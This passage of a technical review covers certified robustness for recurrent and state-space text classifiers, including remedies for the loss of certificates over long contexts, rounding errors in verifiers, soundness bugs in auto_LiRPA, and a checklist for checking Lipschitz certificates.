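To test whether these channels caused the losses, Xie and Alanwar gave every channel slower than 512 steps the radius it would have after a single 1,024-word passage. Among reviews whose unperturbed prediction stayed correct, this restored 92% of the certificates lost with Mamba and 71% of those lost with the minGRU-type network. It could not restore certificates where the added text alone changed the prediction, as happened in 33% to 63% of the minGRU-type network's failures.

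Training on a longer but still finite horizon did not reliably solve the problem. In a separate study of networks that read bytes, the loss covered up to a million repetitions of a 256-byte passage. Three fine-tuned networks were certified on 66% to 71% of reviews alone, but on only 1% to 27% in the limit of infinitely many repetitions. Some time constants reached about 10¹⁸ steps. The perturbations were too small to represent a realistic attack, so this study is evidence only about the mechanism.

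### Remedies and their price

One remedy is to compute the robust loss from the steady-state box. In the example, that box has radius 1 whatever the decay, so slowing the channel has no benefit. Another remedy is to use the box that covers every number of repetitions.

Xie and Alanwar also tried capping the time constants. With a cap of 128 steps, the example channel reaches at least 98% of its final radius within 512 steps, so a loss computed on ordinary training texts includes nearly all of the uncertainty.

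The table compares the remedies, with clean accuracy relative to IBP training with the linear schedule alone.

| Remedy | Clean accuracy, minGRU-type | Clean accuracy, Mamba | Certificates kept when repeated text is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from the steady-state box | −1.1 points | −2.2 points | At least 80% in the limit |
| Cap of 128 steps | +0.5 points | −0.9 points | At least 80% in the limit, 70% for every number of repetitions |
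| Loss for every number of repetitions, cap of 512 steps | −0.3 points | −9.9 points | 96% (minGRU-type) and 99% (Mamba) for every number of repetitions |

The 80% figure for the 128-step cap includes only reviews whose unperturbed prediction stays correct. On Mamba, that cap did not improve the limit by more than the variation between runs.

The last remedy worked well on the minGRU-type network, which reached a clean accuracy of 83.7%. The certificate held for every number of repetitions on 72.2% of reviews, compared with 75.0% for the review alone. The new loss had a similar effect without the cap.

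Mamba's result was less reliable. Two of three runs fell below 78% clean accuracy, and the 95% interval for the average change ranges from a loss of 28.6 points to a gain of 8.8. The linear schedule alone kept 78.5% of Mamba's certificates in the limit, so the collapse in the first study was partly due to that study's schedule.

Capping the time constant also limits how long the network can retain information. With a cap of 512 steps, a channel keeps at most e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, of its old value over 4,096 words. When 4,096 words of neutral text followed the review, tests found no trace of the review in any capped network trained for every number of repetitions. Two of three minGRU-type networks without the cap or the new loss still retained some information about it.

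Forgetting also makes the certificate easier to obtain. Once one passage has nearly erased the starting state, further repetitions change little, so certifying every number of repetitions is close to certifying a single passage. With the last remedy, the certificate for every context built from a one-word set held for 85.5% of reviews on Mamba and 75.7% on the minGRU-type network. When the set contained eight words, it held for no reviews on either network.

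### Accuracy, memory and proof

Interval training is easiest to justify when an application needs a proof for each input. After such training, plain interval bounds certified a large share of reviews against every allowed combination of synonym substitutions.

Interval training lowers clean accuracy, slows training and requires the allowed substitutions to be specified in advance. Bouri and Saoud consider specifying them unrealistic, because an attacker can choose other synonyms. Their penalty needs no synonym list and kept clean accuracy at 89.6%, so it is the better choice if resistance to known attacks is enough. Proving anything about the trained network still requires bounds through the whole sequence. The strongest results for interval training over long contexts come from small two-layer networks on one task, so they may not hold for larger models.

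The right cap depends on how long the network must remember. On a separate memory task, only a cap of 2,048 steps, twice the required memory span, preserved the certificates for every number of repetitions while keeping memory within 5 points of plain IBP training. With that cap, the slowest channel can retain about 61% of its value over the span, compared with 14% for a cap of 512 steps.

No training method can entirely remove the conflict between memory and certification in real diagonal layers. Every decay factor is below 1, so the effect of a review fades as more text follows it. Xie and Alanwar prove that if two reviews have different labels, their predictions cannot both have a certificate that covers later text of every length, because the two outputs become almost equal after enough identical text. Certificates can still cover any amount of text before the review, or later text up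 to a fixed length.

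## Checking a certificate

A claimed certificate can fail because of a programming error, rounding, or a proof that covers something other than what its user needs. The first check requires only the network and can prove a claimed constant wrong.

### Comparing with a lower bound

A valid Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the dual norm of the gradient at every point in its region. One can test a claimed constant by sampling points in the region, computing the gradient at each by ordinary backpropagation, and taking its dual norm. One can then search for larger norms by gradient ascent from the points with the largest values, moving any point that leaves the region back to its edge. If the norm at any point exceeds the claimed constant, the claim is wrong.

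In the two-step example with recurrent weight −0.5, the interval constant was 1.403. The gradient norm is 1.297 at the centre of the box, and a search finds 1.367 at the corner (0.4, 0.4). A wrong constant of 1.35 would therefore pass a test at the centre and fail at the corner.

Comparing random pairs of inputs is a much weaker test than gradient ascent. In Hamelbeck and Schiffer's water-tank experiments, gradient ascent from five random starts did better than ten million random pairs, and the gap widened as the sequences grew longer. They explain that random pairs rarely come close to the worst case when the input space is large.

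Testing random directions underestimates the steepest slope, even for a linear function. With three inflows over 100 steps, the input has 300 numbers. The slope along a random direction is typically about 6% of the steepest slope, and the best of ten million random directions reaches only about 30%. A gradient gives the steepest direction at a point immediately, but sampled gradients can still miss the point where the slope is greatest.

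Rounding also affects output differences. In single precision (float32), rounding alone can shift each output near 0.6 by 3 × 10⁻⁸, so with an input change of 10⁻⁶, the ratio of output change to input change can be off by 0.06. Gradients computed in double precision (float64) avoid this problem.

A large gap between the lower bound and the certified constant can come from a weak search or a loose certified bound, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. The search was weak if more starting points raise the lower bound, and the certified bound was loose if splitting the region reduces the constant. Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute their 30% gap on long sequences to loose bounds, but they used five starting points, which is too few to rule out a weak search.

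Another test is to shrink the region to a single point. The output bounds should then equal the network's output, and the interval Jacobian should equal the ordinary gradient, apart from rounding. Xie and Alanwar ran the output version of this test and also checked their bounds against random points and corners of each box. In 166,600 checks on one GRU and one LSTM, no sampled output fell outside its bounds. Such tests can reveal that a program is unsound but cannot prove that it is sound.

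### Rounding in the certifier

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after most operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. An interval program that rounds to the nearest number can therefore return an upper bound slightly below a value that actually occurs.

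Outward rounding prevents this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three decimal digits, for example, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334]. Xie and Alanwar apply it in float64 as follows:

- After each basic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, they move both bounds outward to the next number the computer can store.
- After functions such as exp and tanh, they move the bounds outward by four such numbers. This is enough if the mathematical library is wrong by at most two units in the last place. The largest error they measured was one unit, but they did not prove the limit.
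- They widen a sum of n products by nu/(1 − nu) times the sum of the absolute products, where u = 2⁻⁵³, and add a tiny allowance for numbers near zero. This covers every order of summation.

Most of the certificates for Mamba, minGRU-type and S4D-type networks were rechecked with this method, and none of those failed. One of the two runs covered 208,020 certificates.

Xie and Alanwar did not recheck the box radii for GRUs and LSTMs, because every certificate would have failed. Outward rounding turns even an unperturbed state into a tiny box, which a gated cell widens at every step. At the growth rates measured earlier, a width of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 1 within 44 to 230 tokens, and these sequences had about 1,460 unperturbed tokens. They suggest using contraction to bound the unperturbed states instead. They also did not recheck their results for zonotopes, disks and CROWN.

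Programs with arbitrary-precision intervals, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, can store as many digits as the user requests, so outward rounding widens the bounds less. For the gated cells, processing 1,460 tokens at the fastest measured growth rate would use up about 530 decimal digits.

Computing with exact fractions avoids rounding but can be very slow. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes a formally verified certifier for feedforward networks that uses exact arithmetic. Computing the layer norms of one colour-image network this way took tens of hours. Murray's float64 version, which tracks rounding error, took 19.5 seconds.

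### Errors in verification software

Xie and Alanwar found soundness errors in auto_LiRPA, the library they used for CROWN. To draw the upper line for an exponential on [l, u], the library divides the rise of the curve by u − l. If the interval is narrower than 10⁻⁸, it divides by 10⁻⁸ instead, which makes the line too flat. On [0, 10⁻⁹], the slope is 0.1 instead of about 1, so the supposed upper line ends below the curve.

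This error is common on long sequences because the effect of a perturbed token shrinks before it reaches later steps. In one Mamba test with a perturbation of 10⁻⁸, 38,071 of the 45,696 inputs to exponentials had intervals this narrow. CROWN's lower bound on the margin was then higher than the margin of an allowed input. The excess was only about 10⁻⁸, but it was 62% of the change in margin that the gradient predicted.

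Xie and Alanwar fixed this by widening such intervals to 10⁻⁸ before computing the lines. Sampled inputs then no longer violated the bounds. They closed a second gap by writing squares as products. The library's forward mode, which carries linear bounds from the input towards the output, also failed the single-point test. In 23 cases, its lower bound for an unperturbed input was above the actual margin.

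### Rounding in the deployed network

A correct proof about real arithmetic does not cover a network that runs in float32. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* how to find inputs for which a verifier's robustness claims are false. The order of operations also matters, since (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that common file formats for exchanging networks do not record enough detail to settle such questions.

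Murray tested whether the slack in a Lipschitz certificate is large enough to cover these errors. For each of three float32 image classifiers deployed in the ordinary way, a search found 30 false certificates from the verified program, all at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii used in practice, 0.141 to 0.3, a search over images with ordinary pixel values found no false certificates.

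An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in float32 it greatly magnifies the rounding errors. The network kept 98.3% accuracy, and the verified program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, the search found an image within that radius that the network classified differently.

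A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead requires

margin > Lε + E,

where E bounds the effect of rounding on the margin throughout the region. This lowered the share of certified images from 95.7% to 95.5% for handwritten digits, but from 46.1% to 18.9% for CIFAR-10. Using measurements from a float64 run to tighten E brought the CIFAR-10 figure back up to 33.0%.

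The method does not yet cover tanh or LSTM networks, because it requires activation functions that the computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU. Rounding also causes problems specific to recurrent networks. In a byte-level Mamba network, Xie and Alanwar found that 11% of the decay factors in the first layer round to exactly 1 in float32. This matters because the steady-state certificates rely on forgetting, and a channel with a decay of 1 forgets nothing at that step.

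### Scope

A bound may cover a single LSTM cell, as Bouri and Saoud's matrix does, or a whole sequence, in which case it accounts for changes at every time step. A simple test is to change the first word of the sequence. If the output changes but the claimed bound on that change is zero, the bound covers only one cell.

If the initial state can vary in use, the lower-bound search should vary it too. If the search then finds a lower bound above the claimed constant, the certificate does not cover those states.

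A constant that holds for long sequences may fail on short ones. This happens in the running example with recurrent weight 0.5, where the exact constant peaks after two steps. A certificate should therefore specify every sequence length it covers.

A certified radius must not exceed the radius of the region on which its constant holds. Many networks rescale their inputs, so the units matter too. If a sensor reading between 0 and 50 becomes a number between −1 and 1, a certified radius of 0.01 means 0.25 in the sensor's own units.

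The network's certified weights and preprocessing must match those in use. Xie and Alanwar publish cryptographic hashes of their word-embedding tables so others can confirm they have the same files.

### The norm

In an appendix to the July 2025 version of their paper, Bouri and Saoud state that the largest entry of their matrix is a Lipschitz constant when the size of a change is its largest coordinate. The function F(x, y) = x + y is a counterexample. Both derivatives are 1, so the matrix is (1, 1) and its largest entry is 1. If x and y both rise by 0.1, the largest coordinate of the change is 0.1, but F rises by 0.2. The constant must therefore be at least 2, which is the row sum.

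Their constant is correct when the input change is measured by the sum of its absolute coordinates, which here is 0.2, the same as the change in F. With the wrong norm, the largest entry can be too small by a factor of up to the number of inputs. An LSTM cell with 64 units and 300-dimensional word vectors has 428 inputs, counting both incoming states.

The mistake affects neither their main inequality, which gives the correct row sum, nor their training penalty.

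Certificates in different norms are also hard to compare. Murray divides a Euclidean radius by the square root of the number of inputs to get a limit on each coordinate. For a digit image with 784 pixels, a Euclidean radius of 0.3 guarantees safety when every pixel changes by up to 0.0107.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of label, so it can never exceed the true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack. It can exceed the true robust accuracy because a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed.

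The introduction to Bouri and Saoud's paper reports 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on film reviews, about 16.7 points above IBP. These figures match the results for bidirectional LSTMs under the particle swarm attack, and the paper's metrics section defines only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The 84.3% is therefore accuracy under one attack, not certified accuracy. The IBP figure measures the same thing, so the two can still be compared.

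A certified percentage can also include wrong predictions. On a two-class physics task, Murray's real-arithmetic baseline certified 82.9% of inputs, although the network classified only 71.9% correctly. Of all inputs, 62.7% were both certified and correctly classified.

Comparing certificates with attacks on the same region gives a final consistency check. If the certified and attacked shares add up to more than 100%, some inputs are in both groups and at least one certificate is false. For CIFAR-10, the baseline certified 46.1% of predictions and attacks changed at least 33.4%, which leaves 20.5% undecided.

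### Checklist

1. Search the certified region for a gradient whose norm exceeds the claimed constant.
2. Shrink the region to a point and compare the bounds with the network's actual output and gradient.
3. Confirm that the program rounds outward, and find out which results its authors rechecked.
4. If the network runs in float32 or lower precision, look for a rounding allowance in the margin.
5. Match the time steps, initial states, sequence lengths, input units and weights to the intended use.
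6. Test the norm on F(x, y) = x + y.
7. For a percentage, ask whether it counts proofs or failed attacks, and whether it includes wrong predictions.
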